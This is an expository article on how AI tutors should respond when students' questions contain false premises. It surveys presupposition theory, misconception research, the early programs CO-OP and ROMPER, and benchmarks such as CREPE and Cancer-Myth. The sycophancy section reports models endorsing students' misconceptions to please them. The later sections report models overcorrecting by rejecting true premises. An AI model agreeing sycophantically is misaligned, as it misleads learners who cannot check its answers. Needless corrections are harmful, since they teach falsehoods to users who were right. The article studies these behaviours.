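# How an AI tutor should respond when a student's question contains a false premise

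## False premises in students' questions and three ways to respond

A false premise is something untrue that a question takes for granted. Students' questions often contain one, because people tend to ask about things they do not yet understand. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) found false premises in about a quarter of the questions they collected from Reddit. A student in London might ask a tutor, "Why is it hotter in summer, when the Earth is closest to the Sun?" But the Earth is farthest from the Sun during London's summer. A younger student might ask why 1/2 + 1/3 makes 2/5, when the sum is actually 5/6.

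A tutor can correct the premise by telling the student that it is false and, usually, what is true instead. The tutor can also answer the question as asked without challenging the premise. The third option is Socratic redirection, in which the tutor replies with questions meant to lead the student to the error.

Human teachers have always had to make this choice, and developers of AI tutors now do too. These tutors run on language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate replies. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) explains that most earlier tutoring software worked as an adaptive set of problems with hints and feedback. The program asked the questions. Students can ask a language model anything in their own words, so their questions can contain false premises.

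### Premises, presuppositions and misconceptions

Linguists call this kind of premise a presupposition, meaning information that a speaker treats as already settled between the people talking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes a common test, which is to deny the sentence or turn it into a question and check whether the speaker still takes the information for granted. Someone who says "It was Anna who broke the window", "It wasn't Anna who broke the window" or "Was it Anna who broke the window?" takes for granted that somebody broke it.

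The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives a stricter definition of a question's presupposition, from the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel. A question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. A reply that denies the presupposition is a corrective answer, which most theorists do not count as a direct answer.

Under this definition, only the fraction question presupposes its false claim in the strict sense, because nothing can explain why 1/2 + 1/3 makes 2/5. The summer question puts its false statement in a side clause and still has a true answer, which involves the tilt of the Earth and holds whatever the distance to the Sun. The philosopher Stephen Yablo, in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, calls a false presupposition catastrophic when it stops a sentence from doing its main job, and non-catastrophic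 when the sentence can still do it. Yablo was writing about statements, but the distinction also applies to questions. The non-catastrophic kind may well be harder for a tutor, who can give a true answer without addressing the error.

Unlike a premise, which is part of a question, a misconception is something a student believes. Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994), in *Misconceptions Reconceived*, use the word for a conception that produces a systematic pattern of errors. Such beliefs grow out of earlier learning, in class or in everyday life, and can persist after lessons meant to correct them. Answering 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 is a typical example. Pupils often treat the top and bottom of a fraction as two separate whole numbers, according to *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions*, so they add 1 and 1, then 2 and 3. *The role of math anxiety* describes the misuse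 of whole-number strategies as common even among teachers and mathematical experts.

The belief about summer also has a sensible origin. A hand feels warmer as it nears a campfire, and *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* suggests that experiences like this reinforce the idea that the Earth is nearest the Sun in summer. In *Handling Pupils' Misconceptions*, Olivier (1989) quotes Léonard and Sackur-Grisvard, who say wrong ideas last because they are "not always incorrect". For example, adding the tops and bottoms of fractions works for a basketball player who scores with 1 shot out of 2 and then 1 out of 3, which makes 2 out of 5 overall. Some educators dislike the word "misconception" for this reason. Peter Hewson, a professor of science education, told Education Week (1999) that students have their ideas "for good reasons".

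### Three replies to the summer question

NASA's *What Causes the Seasons?* gives the facts for a reply. The Earth is nearest the Sun in January, at 91.4 million miles, and farthest in July, at 94.5 million. That difference is small relative to the total distance and has little effect on the weather. Seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis. In June the North Pole leans toward the Sun, so sunlight strikes the Northern Hemisphere more directly.

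A tutor who corrects the premise might write: "The Earth is farthest from the Sun in July. London is hotter then because the northern half of the Earth tilts toward the Sun, so the sunlight is more direct and the days are longer." This answer is short and true, and it makes the error clear. But the tutor has done all the thinking, and a student can accept the correction, or even repeat it, without changing their belief. Olivier warned that directly teaching a correct procedure often changes what pupils do only for a while, because it leaves the cause of the error in place. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, also discuss the objection that strong correction can make some learners less engaged or less persistent.

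A tutor who answers the question as asked might say, "Because the Sun is higher in the sky in summer and the days are longer, so the ground takes in more heat." This is true and gives the student what they asked for, but it doesn't mention distance, and the student may well take the silence for agreement. Philosophers of language call the tutor's response accommodation. When a speaker takes something new for granted, the hearer usually accepts it without comment. This is convenient when a friend mentions a sister the hearer didn't know about, but in a lesson it lets an error become one of the conversation's shared assumptions. The student may now believe that summer has two causes, the Earth's tilt and its closeness to the Sun.

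A worse way to answer the question as asked is to build on the premise, as in "Because a closer Sun gives more heat." The fraction question can be answered as asked only in this worse way, because any direct answer has to explain an incorrect sum, for instance by telling the student that you add the tops and then the bottoms.

A tutor who prefers Socratic redirection could ask, "When it is summer in London, what season is it in Sydney?" A student who knows it is winter there then has to reconcile that with the idea that distance from the Sun causes the seasons. Science-Education-Research's *summer occurs when the Earth is nearest the Sun* points out that if distance were the cause, both hemispheres would have the same season at the same time. The Vatican Observatory makes the argument with the example of a winter phone call from Arizona to a friend in Sydney. For the fraction question, a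 tutor could ask whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. It is less, so the student has added something to a half and got a smaller number.

Questions like these leave most of the work to the student, which Vanacore and colleagues consider a mark of expert tutoring. They add that subtle cues are not always enough, and that expert tutors help more directly when a student is stuck. For example, a student who knows nothing about Australian seasons cannot begin to answer the question about Sydney.

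The Sydney argument shows that distance cannot be the main cause of the seasons, but a student cannot work out from it when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The student cannot see this in the sky either, because the Sun's apparent width changes by only about 3 percent over the year, too little to notice with the naked eye, according to Scientific American's *Earth's Aphelion Isn't the Reason for the Seasons*. Somebody eventually has to tell the student, and limiting the number of questions is one way to make sure that happens. The instructions for the mathematics tutor in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) allow the language model six replies made of questions. If the student still has the wrong equation, the model must state the right one and explain it.

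### Kinds of premise

The best reply probably depends on the kind of premise. The five-part classification below is new, but it draws on research on mathematics teaching and on language models.

Some false premises are only slips. Olivier describes slips as careless, occasional mistakes that both experts and novices make and readily correct themselves. A student who rewrites 1/2 + 1/3 correctly as 3/6 + 2/6, and then asks why the total is 4/6, has probably miscounted. "Check that last addition" should be enough, and a lesson on common denominators would waste the student's time.

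A misconception can produce a question that looks the same, and the tutor cannot always tell from one wrong answer whether the student has one. A second problem may make this clear. A student who says that 1/4 + 1/5 makes 2/9 is following a rule. But the tutor has to choose the second problem with some care. Olivier describes pupils who think 0.532 is larger than 0.62 because 532 is larger than 62. These pupils get every comparison right as long as the two decimals have the same number of digits, so neither they nor their teacher will suspect anything.

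Some false premises are simplifications that suit the student's level. A thirteen-year-old who asks what keeps the electrons orbiting the nucleus assumes that electrons travel around it as planets travel around the Sun, which is false. Many school courses teach this picture anyway, and a tutor can reasonably answer within it, perhaps adding that it is a model. Kasneci and Kasneci hold that a tutor should keep to a simplified but accurate account that fits the learner's level. How much a tutor can simplify is open to dispute. Yu and colleagues, who relied on the most popular Reddit comment to judge each question, list "light bounces off objects" as a false presupposition, yet a first lesson on mirrors could hardly do without it. But if a student asks why orbiting electrons do not lose energy and spiral into the nucleus, the tutor has to give up the simplification, because it created the puzzle.

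Students also assume things for the sake of argument. A student who asks, "Suppose the Earth's axis stood upright. Why would London have no summer?" knows the premise is false, so correcting it would miss the point. The word "suppose" makes this clear, but it is harder to see when the student wrote "suppose" three messages earlier and now asks only, "So why does London have no summer?" A tutor that reads only the last message will mistake the assumption for the student's belief and correct it.

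Finally, the tutor may be wrong about the premise. A student in Sydney can ask the summer question in the same words, and the premise is true there because Sydney's summer includes January, when the Earth is closest to the Sun. A tutor that gives the standard correction, "The Earth is farthest from the Sun in summer", has rejected a true premise, an error known as overcorrection. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) includes among its criteria for judging replies that a strong tutor does not invent errors or suggest corrections to work that is already right.

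Simply agreeing with the Sydney student is not enough either. The student may think that Sydney is hot in January because the Earth is close to the Sun, but this is wrong, since London is just as close then and is cold. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) deals with the equivalent problem in mathematics, where a student can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning and a tutor that checks only the answer will miss the error. The tutor should tell the Sydney student that the premise is right but that something else causes the heat.

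An AI tutor often does not know where the student lives. It can ask, or it can name the month so that its answer is true in both hemispheres: "The Earth is closest to the Sun in January, which is winter in London and summer in Sydney." This answer also gives the student a reason to doubt that distance from the Sun causes the seasons.

### How a tutor's duty differs from a search engine's

A search engine only has to supply the right information, but a tutor is responsible for what the student can do later, alone, in an examination or in next year's course. A complete and accurate answer can therefore be poor tutoring if the student learns nothing from it that they could use again. A tutor may do well to hold the answer back for a few minutes, provided the student eventually reaches it.

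Students also have trouble catching a tutor's mistakes. Kasneci and Kasneci call tutoring a "high-trust, low-verification setting". A student who believes that 1/2 + 1/3 equals 2/5 has no reason to check it, especially after a tutor has explained why it does.

This is why sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy, matters so much in tutoring. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between replies, and Kasneci and Kasneci argue that such training can reward a smooth conversation over a correct one. A model may also let a false premise pass because it failed to notice it, which is not sycophancy. Kasneci and Kasneci accept tactful and cautious corrections, but object when a tutor endorses a misconception or is vague about it because the student has pressed for agreement.

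Researchers usually check whether students have learned from a tutor by giving a post-test, which students take without help after the instruction. Some post-tests repeat the problems from the lesson. Others measure transfer, the use of what a student has learned on a problem the lesson didn't cover. For example, repeating that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons only shows that a student remembers the sentence, but a student shows transfer by working out what the seasons would be like on a planet with no tilt.

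When researchers compare two groups of students, they often report an effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. If students with a tutor average 74 points, students without one average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored student would do better than about 66 percent of the students without a tutor.

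## CO-OP and ROMPER: early programs that corrected the questioner

Long before today's language models, computer scientists faced the problem of false premises in programs that let people question a database in ordinary English. In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), S. Jerrold Kaplan argued that such a program can mislead users even when its answers are correct. Casual users often don't know what a database contains, so they ask about things that do not exist.

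### Why a correct answer can mislead

Kaplan started from the conversational convention that people who ask a sincere question must think more than one answer is possible, since otherwise they would have no reason to ask. A listener can therefore infer some of the questioner's beliefs from the question alone.

Kaplan, much like Belnap and Steel, held that a question presupposes whatever every direct answer implies. "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John takes weekly lessons, because any day given as an answer implies it. A question presumes a statement if all but one of its direct answers imply it. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took them, because "yes" implies this and "no" does not. A question with a false presupposition has no correct direct answer, but one with a false presumption can have one, and a program that gives it will say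 something true without correcting the error.

Kaplan's example is a shopper who asks, "Which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners?" about a store that has no knives. "None" is true, but the shopper will still think that some departments sell knives. Kaplan held that a cooperative speaker has to correct the mistake, because leaving it uncorrected implicitly confirms it. "No departments sell knives" corrects it and also answers the original question. Kaplan called such a reply a corrective indirect response. He called the habit of giving narrow, literally correct answers "stonewalling".

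He illustrated stonewalling with an invented dialogue. A user asks which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and the program replies "Nil", meaning the empty set. The user asks whether anyone failed the course, and the program replies "No." The user asks how many people passed, and it replies "Zero." Only then does the user think to ask whether the course was given that term, and the answer is again "No." All four replies are true, but after the second, the user could reasonably conclude that everyone had passed. A helpful clerk would have said at the start that nobody taught CIS500 that spring.

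*Preventing False Inferences* (Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, 1984) is based on a broader rule that speakers whose words might imply something false should add whatever is needed to prevent that inference. The rule applies even when the question contains no error. If someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor, a colleague might reply, "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure", because most associate professors do. The student in Sydney, whose premise is true, needs the same kind of reply.

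### How CO-OP found the false premise

Kaplan built a program, CO-OP, that gave corrective indirect responses. It needed only an ordinary database and a dictionary linking English words to the database's contents. CO-OP first turned the question into a graph, in which each point stood for a set of things the question mentioned and each line stood for a relation between two sets. For example, "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" produces a chain of four sets, with lines linking students to Fs, Fs to courses, and courses to Linguistics.

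The program then ran the whole question against the database. If it found any students, it listed them with their courses and did no further checking. If it found none, it looked for the reason. Anyone who asks this question assumes that there are students, that there are linguistics courses, that students got Fs in courses, and so on. Each assumption matches a connected piece of the graph, and CO-OP ran each piece as a separate query. The chain has nine such pieces apart from the whole: four single sets, three linked pairs and two linked triples.

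Suppose a user asks which students got Fs in linguistics courses, but the university offers no linguistics courses. The search for Fs in those courses returns nothing, and so does the search for the courses themselves. CO-OP would report the smallest part of the query that returned nothing, by replying "I don't know of any linguistics courses." Replying that it knew of no Fs in linguistics courses would also be truthful, but would leave the user believing that the courses exist. The correction answers the original question too, because nobody can fail a course that does not exist.

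CO-OP took the assumptions from the wording of the question, so the same procedure would work on a database about any subject. But it could be slow. In *An Overview of Cooperative Answering*, Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker (1992) noted that the search for failed parts can grow exponentially with the length of the question, a problem Kaplan had not considered. They thought the search might still be worthwhile, since a user who learns why a question failed will not waste time on others that must fail too.

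Kaplan demonstrated CO-OP on a working database at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. His imagined user, the head of a computer science department looking for research money, asked, "Who sponsors active projects in mass storage?" CO-OP replied, "I don't know of any projects in mass storage." The user later asked who "the contact" at NASA Headquarters was, but there was one for each project. CO-OP printed the full list without pointing out the mistake.

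CO-OP checked a question's assumptions only when the question had no answer, so it could leave a false premise uncorrected whenever it had an answer to report. The summer question carries the same risk because it has a true answer.

### How ROMPER chose a correction

CO-OP's method does little to correct errors about what is possible. Kathleen McCoy's *Reasoning on a Highlighted User Model to Respond to Misconceptions* (1988) discusses the question "Which faculty take courses?" The university has both faculty and courses, so neither part of the question is wrong by itself. A reply of "none" is true but leaves the user thinking that faculty could take courses. Another researcher, Mays, had proposed adding that faculty teach courses and students take them. McCoy objected that in a complicated subject such replies could become long and include facts the user did not care about. She wanted the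 correction to address the user's probable reason for the error.

To find out how people correct misconceptions, McCoy studied transcripts of conversations between people, and of people consulting what they believed were expert systems. When an error mattered to the conversation, the correction typically included a denial, the truth, and a justification that often refuted whatever might have supported the error. *Correcting Object-Related Misconceptions* (1984) gives the example of a person who thinks whales are fish. The expert says that they are mammals, grants that they have fins and live in water, but explains that they are warm-blooded and feed their young with milk.

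McCoy's program, ROMPER, produced replies of this kind for two classes of error. In a misclassification, the user puts something in the wrong category, for example by calling a whale a fish. In a misattribution, the user assumes something has a property it lacks. *The ROMPER System* (McCoy, 1986) gives the example "What is the interest rate on this stock?" ROMPER chose its justification by searching a user model, a record of what the user probably believed. For each class of error, it tried the possibilities in the order shown here.

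| Error | What the user model contains | What follows the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Whales are fish | Whales resemble fish in general | The truth, the shared features, then the features that separate whales from fish |
| Whales are fish | Whales resemble a particular fish, such as sharks | The truth, the resemblance to sharks, then the features that make whales mammals |
| Whales are fish | Neither resemblance | Only the truth, that whales are mammals |
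| Stock has an interest rate | A similar object, a bond, has one | "Were you thinking of a bond?" |
| Stock has an interest rate | Stock has a similar property, a dividend | "Did you mean dividend?" |
| Stock has an interest rate | Neither | Nothing more |

Whether two things seem similar depends on what people have been talking about, so ROMPER gave each property a weight that changed with the conversation. To compare two objects, it added the weights of the properties they shared and subtracted the weights of those that differed, using a formula adapted from the psychologist Amos Tversky. In McCoy's example, a user asks about the penalty for cashing in a Treasury bill early, but Treasury bills have no such penalty. Two other investments in the database, money market certificates and Treasury bonds, do have one.

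If the user has been discussing ways to save, time to maturity and minimum purchase each get a weight of 1, and safety gets 0.5. Treasury bills match money market certificates on the first two and differ on safety, for a score of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Treasury bills match Treasury bonds only on safety, for a score of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. ROMPER therefore asks whether the user was thinking of money market certificates. If the conversation has been about who issues the investments, the new weights give the certificates −2.5 and the bonds 2.5, so ROMPER suggests Treasury bonds.

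A correction in this style could help the student in London. The tutor would say that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in July, agree that things get hotter nearer a fire, and explain that the Earth's distance changes too little to cause the seasons. Education researchers have since found that refutations like this can improve learning. McCoy's approach also had an advantage over the tutoring programs of the time, most of which stored a list of known misconceptions with a reply to each. Those programs could not correct an error that was not on the list.

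But ROMPER's input already included the error and the current topic, and McCoy assumed that a user model was available and that the program's own facts were correct. A tutor has to work out most of this from a few messages. If it guesses wrongly why a student believes something, it may spend half its reply refuting an argument the student never thought of. ROMPER's fallback of denying the error and stating the truth seems sensible when a tutor has little evidence about why the student made the error.

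### When answering as asked is enough

Neither Kaplan nor McCoy thought every error deserves a correction. McCoy's 1984 paper allows a program to ignore or briefly correct a misconception that does not matter to the task. A student who asks, "How did Einstein, who failed maths at school, explain the photoelectric effect?" has repeated a myth, but a physics tutor could reasonably explain the effect without correcting it. A short correction would also do little harm.

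Leaving an error unmentioned is also harmless when the answer makes it obvious. The user who asked for "the contact" at NASA Headquarters could see from the list that there were several, so pointing this out would have been pedantic. But a student could read an explanation of the Earth's tilt and still miss the error about distance.

In a third case, the person answering doesn't know whether the premise is true. Joshi's *A Note on Partial Match of Descriptions* (1978) considers the question "Is the red book on the table?" when a database lists exactly one book and doesn't record its colour. The program can identify the book and its location, so it could answer, and it has no grounds for denying that the book is red. It is less clear whether the program should also record the book as red. Joshi pointed out that people tend not to accept new information from a question without comment. If someone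 is asked when the plumber left and didn't know the visitor was a plumber, they will probably say so. A tutor could likewise answer the question and mention that it has not checked the premise.

These exceptions apply less often to a tutor than to a database, because the student is trying to learn the subject and an error that is irrelevant to the current question may matter in a later lesson.

There is also evidence that a question's premise can enter people's memories. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Elizabeth Loftus (1975) showed 150 university students a video of a car accident and gave them a written questionnaire. Half the students had to say how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", although the video showed no barn. The other half answered the same question without the mention of a barn. A week later, 17.3 percent of the first group said they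 had seen a barn, compared with 2.7 percent of the second.

The word "barn" alone might have caused this, so Loftus ran another experiment with three groups of 50. After a film, one group answered questions that presupposed things not in the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The second group answered direct questions about the same things, such as whether they had seen a school bus. The third answered neither kind. When Loftus asked everyone the direct questions a week later, the groups wrongly said yes 29.2, 15.6 and 8.4 percent of the time. The second and third groups did not differ significantly, so mentioning an object cannot by itself account for most of the effect. Loftus suggested that people treat what a question presupposes as something they already know, and add it to memory if they find no match there.

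The students in Loftus's experiments read questions someone else had written. A student who asks about summer already has the false belief, and Loftus did not test whether a listener's silence strengthens it. Her results are more relevant to a tutor who builds on the premise, as in "Because a closer Sun gives more heat", because the student then reads the false statement in someone else's words.

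The effect also depends on trust. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory Pragmatic Constraints*, showed 106 students slides of an accident and then asked some of them questions that presupposed four things not in the slides. Two days later, students who knew nothing about the source of the questions reported seeing an average of 0.94 of these things. The average was 0.54 among students who had read that the questions came from the lawyer of the driver who hit the other car, close to the 0.43 among students whose questions had no false presuppositions. Most students have no reason to suspect that a tutor wants to mislead them, so a tutor's false statements are more dangerous than a lawyer's.

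### What a database makes easier

CO-OP could correct its users because it had complete records to check. If the university's records show no linguistics courses, there almost certainly are none. A language model has no such records for all of science and history, and it often answers a question without correcting its false premise.

Database users also have different goals from students. The department head in Kaplan's example needed to find research money and had nothing to gain from discovering the false premise without help. Kaplan argued from the conventions of conversation and McCoy from the habits of human experts, and neither measured what users remembered or could work out later. In the CIS500 dialogue, the user took four questions to discover that the course had not run, and a correction at the start would have saved three of them. A student might learn something from asking those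 three questions, so a tutor cannot assume that the quickest correction is the best one.

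## CREPE and later tests: whether a model notices a false premise

Without records like CO-OP's, a language model has to notice a false premise from what it learned in training and any documents it can look up. Since 2022, researchers have compiled several question sets to test whether models do.

### Building CREPE from Reddit questions

Yu and colleagues took the questions in CREPE from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, often of science. One user asked how any action can happen if everything has an equal and opposite reaction, since the two should balance out. The false premise is that both forces act on the same object. When a swimmer pushes off a pool wall, one force acts on the wall and the other on the swimmer, so they do not cancel.

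Spotting a premise like this often takes an expert, and experts are expensive, so Yu and colleagues relied on the forum's readers, who vote for the comments they find best. The team assumed that the top comment was probably right and would probably point out any error in the question. Annotators read each question with its top comment and threw out questions that were subjective or depended on personal experience. They then decided whether the comment identified a false premise and, if it did, wrote down the premise and a correction. Two annotators worked on each question separately, and a third voted when they disagreed.

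CREPE contains 8,466 labelled questions, 26 percent of them with a false premise. Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of the false premises by type. Only 14 percent were stated in a separate clause, as in the summer question. Many were harder to see. For example, one user asked how martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking their hands, which assumes that the blocks are strong. According to the top comment, the blocks are not very strong, and martial artists hit them at their weakest points.

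CREPE sets two tasks. In detection, a program decides whether a question contains a false premise. In writing, it receives a question with a false premise and must state the premise and correct it. Yu and colleagues scored detection by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 score combines the share of the program's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of the label's real cases that the program finds. Averaging the two scores prevents a program from scoring well by always choosing the more common label.

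| Who or what judged the question | Macro-F1 on the test questions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 47.8 |
| Program that saw only the question | 66.9 |
| Best program that searched Wikipedia | 67.1 |
| Program that saw the top comment | 75.6 |
| People who searched the web | 70.9 |
| People who saw the top comment | 85.1 |

Searching Wikipedia barely helped, mostly because the search didn't find passages that addressed the false premise. The people's scores also show that the task doesn't always have a clear answer. Yu and colleagues examined 44 errors by people who had searched the web and attributed 43 percent to real disagreement over what the question meant or whether its error was worth correcting.

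Writing a correction was even harder. On a scale from 0 to 3, human raters gave 0.6 to corrections from the programs that searched Wikipedia and 2.7 to those from the annotators, although the programs' sentences were almost perfectly fluent. Yu and colleagues also tried a version of GPT-3, then a leading language model, on the question about equal and opposite reactions, and none of its replies identified the misunderstanding. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

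### Later question sets

*Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced FalseQA. Twenty people wrote its 2,365 questions with obvious false premises, such as "How far can a fish walk on the street?", then changed each question as little as possible to make its premise true. (QA)² consists of real search-engine queries. Daswani, Sawant and Kim (2024) generated the questions in Syn-QA² by swapping names in a database of facts, which produced questions such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?"

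*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 questions that language models wrote around common myths and that cancer physicians checked. In one, someone says that friends have told their 70-year-old mother, who has advanced lymphoma, that she will get no treatment, and asks what to expect. The reply should mention that even advanced lymphoma is sometimes curable, but a model might only describe end-of-life care. None of the models tested fully corrected more than 30 percent of the false premises. But the researchers had deliberately kept questions that a model had already failed, so this figure overstates how often models fail with ordinary patients.

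A developer could instruct the model to watch for false premises. According to the *Cancer-Myth* project's website, improved instructions raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, from 41 to 88 percent on these questions. But its accuracy on similar questions without a false premise fell from 96 to 68 percent, as it started to correct patients who were right.

### Why catching more errors leads to overcorrection

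Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, investigated whether this trade-off is general. They used true- and false-premise questions from CREPE, (QA)², Syn-QA² and Cancer-Myth. Their models were Gemini 3 Flash, a large commercial model from Google, and smaller versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Olmo, which anyone can download. They compared simply asking the question with several ways of making a model more alert:

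- telling it to look for errors in the question before replying
- making it first decide, yes or no, whether the question has a false premise
- having a program rewrite its instructions again and again and keep the versions that scored best
- splitting the question into its premises, checking each one, and basing the reply on the results
- training the model further on examples, or switching off parts of it that earlier researchers had linked to accepting false premises

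They also varied the evidence, giving a model no documents, the four most relevant passages, or every passage they had collected for the question. Gemini could also search the web.

Gemini 3 Flash graded the replies from 1 to 5. For a false-premise question, a reply scores 1 if it ignores or reinforces the error, 3 if it only expresses doubt, and 5 if it clearly rejects the premise and explains why. For a true-premise question, a reply scores 1 if it tells the user the premise is false and 5 if it answers normally. This second scale does not measure whether the answer is correct, so a confident wrong answer could still score 5. Wang and colleagues compared Gemini's grades with those of three graduate students and found that Gemini agreed with the other graders at least as well as each student did.

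In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false premises also rejected more true ones. When Gemini answered the Cancer-Myth questions directly, without documents, it scored 5 on 29 percent of the false-premise questions and on all of the true-premise ones. When it first had to decide whether a question contained a false premise, it scored 5 on 92 percent of the false-premise questions but on only 5 percent of the true-premise ones.

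Gemini did much better on CREPE, whose questions were not chosen to make models fail. Without special instructions, it scored 5 on 70 percent of the false-premise questions and nearly all the true-premise ones. When it had to look for a false premise first, it scored 5 on 81 percent of the false-premise questions but only 37 percent of the true-premise ones.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave the models premises that people had already identified and asked only whether each was true or false. The models rejected nearly all the false premises, but also many of the true ones.

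| Premises from | Model and evidence | False premises rejected | True premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | Gemini 3 Flash, none | 93% | 33% |
| Cancer-Myth | Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 31% |
| Cancer-Myth | Llama 3 8B, none | 97% | 22% |
| Syn-QA² | Gemini 3 Flash, none | 92% | 74% |
| Syn-QA² | Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 94% | 76% |
| Syn-QA² | Llama 3 8B, none | 96% | 23% |

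A program that called every premise false would score 100 percent in the third column and 0 in the fourth, and Llama's scores are close to that. Longer reasoning did not help either. With four passages to read, Gemini accepted 68 percent of the true premises in Syn-QA², but only 53 percent when it reasoned at length first.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject premises simply because they cannot confirm them. Some of the cancer premises may be impossible to confirm, since no document can show that a user's nephew has a tumour. A tutor will face the same problem when a student writes, "My teacher said we could ignore air resistance."

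Errors also compound when a question has several premises. If a checker accepts each true premise 76 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept all three premises of a sound question only 44 percent of the time (0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76), and the student would get a needless correction the other 56 percent.

### How often a tutor should expect a false premise

Whether a more alert method is worthwhile depends on how many questions contain a false premise. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found false premises in about 13 percent.

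This estimate is rough. Sampling error alone makes anything from 8 to 21 percent plausible, and pairs of annotators agreed on only 85 percent of the questions. The annotators also skipped questions they lacked the expertise to judge, and those may be the questions in which people make the most mistakes.

Wang and colleagues use the share of false-premise questions to combine a method's two scores:

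expected score = P·F + (1 − P)·T

Here P is the share of questions with a false premise, F is the average score on those questions, and T is the average score on true-premise questions. Suppose that one tutor rarely corrects anyone and has F = 1.5 and T = 4.9, while another often corrects and has F = 4.5 and T = 3.5. These scores are invented. At P = 0.13, the tutors' expected scores are:

- rarely corrects: 0.13 × 1.5 + 0.87 × 4.9 = 4.46
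- often corrects: 0.13 × 4.5 + 0.87 × 3.5 = 3.63

The tutor that often corrects gains 3 points over the other tutor on each question with a false premise and loses 1.4 on each question without one. If P is the share of questions with a false premise, the two tutors tie when 3P = 1.4(1 − P), so P is about 0.32. The tutor that often corrects would do better if P were higher than that.

Gemini's actual scores on CREPE, without documents, are stronger evidence for restraint. Simply answering gives averages of F = 3.86 and T = 5.0, for an expected score of 4.85. Looking for a false premise first gives F = 4.34 and T = 2.89, for an expected score of 3.08, and would score higher than simply answering only if more than about 81 percent of questions had a false premise. Wang and colleagues got better results with a gentler method, tuning the instructions on both kinds of question. Gemini then averaged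 F = 4.30 and T = 4.60, which would beat simply answering if more than about 47 percent of questions had a false premise.

The formula gives equal weight to points lost on either kind of question, but a tutor's developer might weight them differently. With the invented scores and P = 0.13, the tutor that often corrects scores higher if a point lost on a false-premise question counts more than about three times as much as one lost on a true-premise question. A developer could defend that weight by arguing that a missed misconception will cause errors for years. But overcorrection can also teach something false, as it would with the student in Sydney.

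The value of P in tutoring is uncertain. CREPE's 26 percent may be closer to it than the WildChat figure, because people on the forum are trying to understand something unfamiliar. But the percentage depends heavily on what counts as a false premise. Yu and colleagues mention another team that found false premises in only 10 percent of questions from the same forum, because it did not count premises that a comment rejected only in part. Using their own definition, Yu and colleagues found false premises in fewer than 5 percent of a heavily filtered set of Google searches.

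Experts ask questions with false premises too. Yu and colleagues also looked at 48 questions that specialists in language processing had asked about papers in their field and that could not be answered from those papers. A quarter of the questions had a false premise.

Data from students suggest a higher figure, though they cover answers rather than questions. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, by Moiz Imran and Sahan Bulathwela, uses 20,964 responses from Eedi, a mathematics platform for schools, and about 40 percent of them showed a misconception. But Eedi's questions are designed to expose misconceptions, and a student who has one won't necessarily ask a question that assumes it.

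The two invented tutors do equally well when P is 32 percent, so if P in tutoring is somewhere between 13 and 40 percent, neither is clearly better. Counting false premises in students' own questions, by subject and age, would give a better basis for choosing between them. P also changes within a lesson. A student who has just written 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and asks why the answer isn't in the back of the book is much more likely to be relying on a false premise than one who asks what a denominator is.

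### Why models answer as asked

A model may accept a false premise even when it can answer correctly about the premise itself, so ignorance is only part of the explanation. Hu and colleagues asked five models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and GPT-3 said they are. When asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, GPT-3 and three of the other models answered correctly. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models had the knowledge but didn't use it because questions with false premises are rare in their training text.

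Hu and colleagues trained models on just 256 false-premise questions, and the larger ones could then tell false-premise questions from true-premise ones more than 70 percent of the time. When the researchers added ordinary questions to the training, a model identified 86.7 percent of the false premises and wrongly rejected only 1.4 percent of ordinary questions.

That seems to escape the trade-off, but Wang and colleagues got much worse results with the same method. After training on Cancer-Myth, Qwen rejected all the true-premise questions about cancer. All the cancer questions in its training had false premises, and the true-premise questions came from another set, so Qwen may have learned to reject any question about cancer. Similarly, a tutor could learn to correct every question about fractions if all the fraction questions in its training contained mistakes. Hu and colleagues had guarded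 against this shortcut by pairing each false-premise question with a nearly identical true-premise one.

Another explanation draws on how people converse. Listeners usually accommodate, or go along with, what a speaker takes for granted, but they also stay alert to the chance that the speaker is wrong, which philosophers and psychologists call epistemic vigilance. Wang and colleagues cite *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (2026), in which Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky use these two ideas to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

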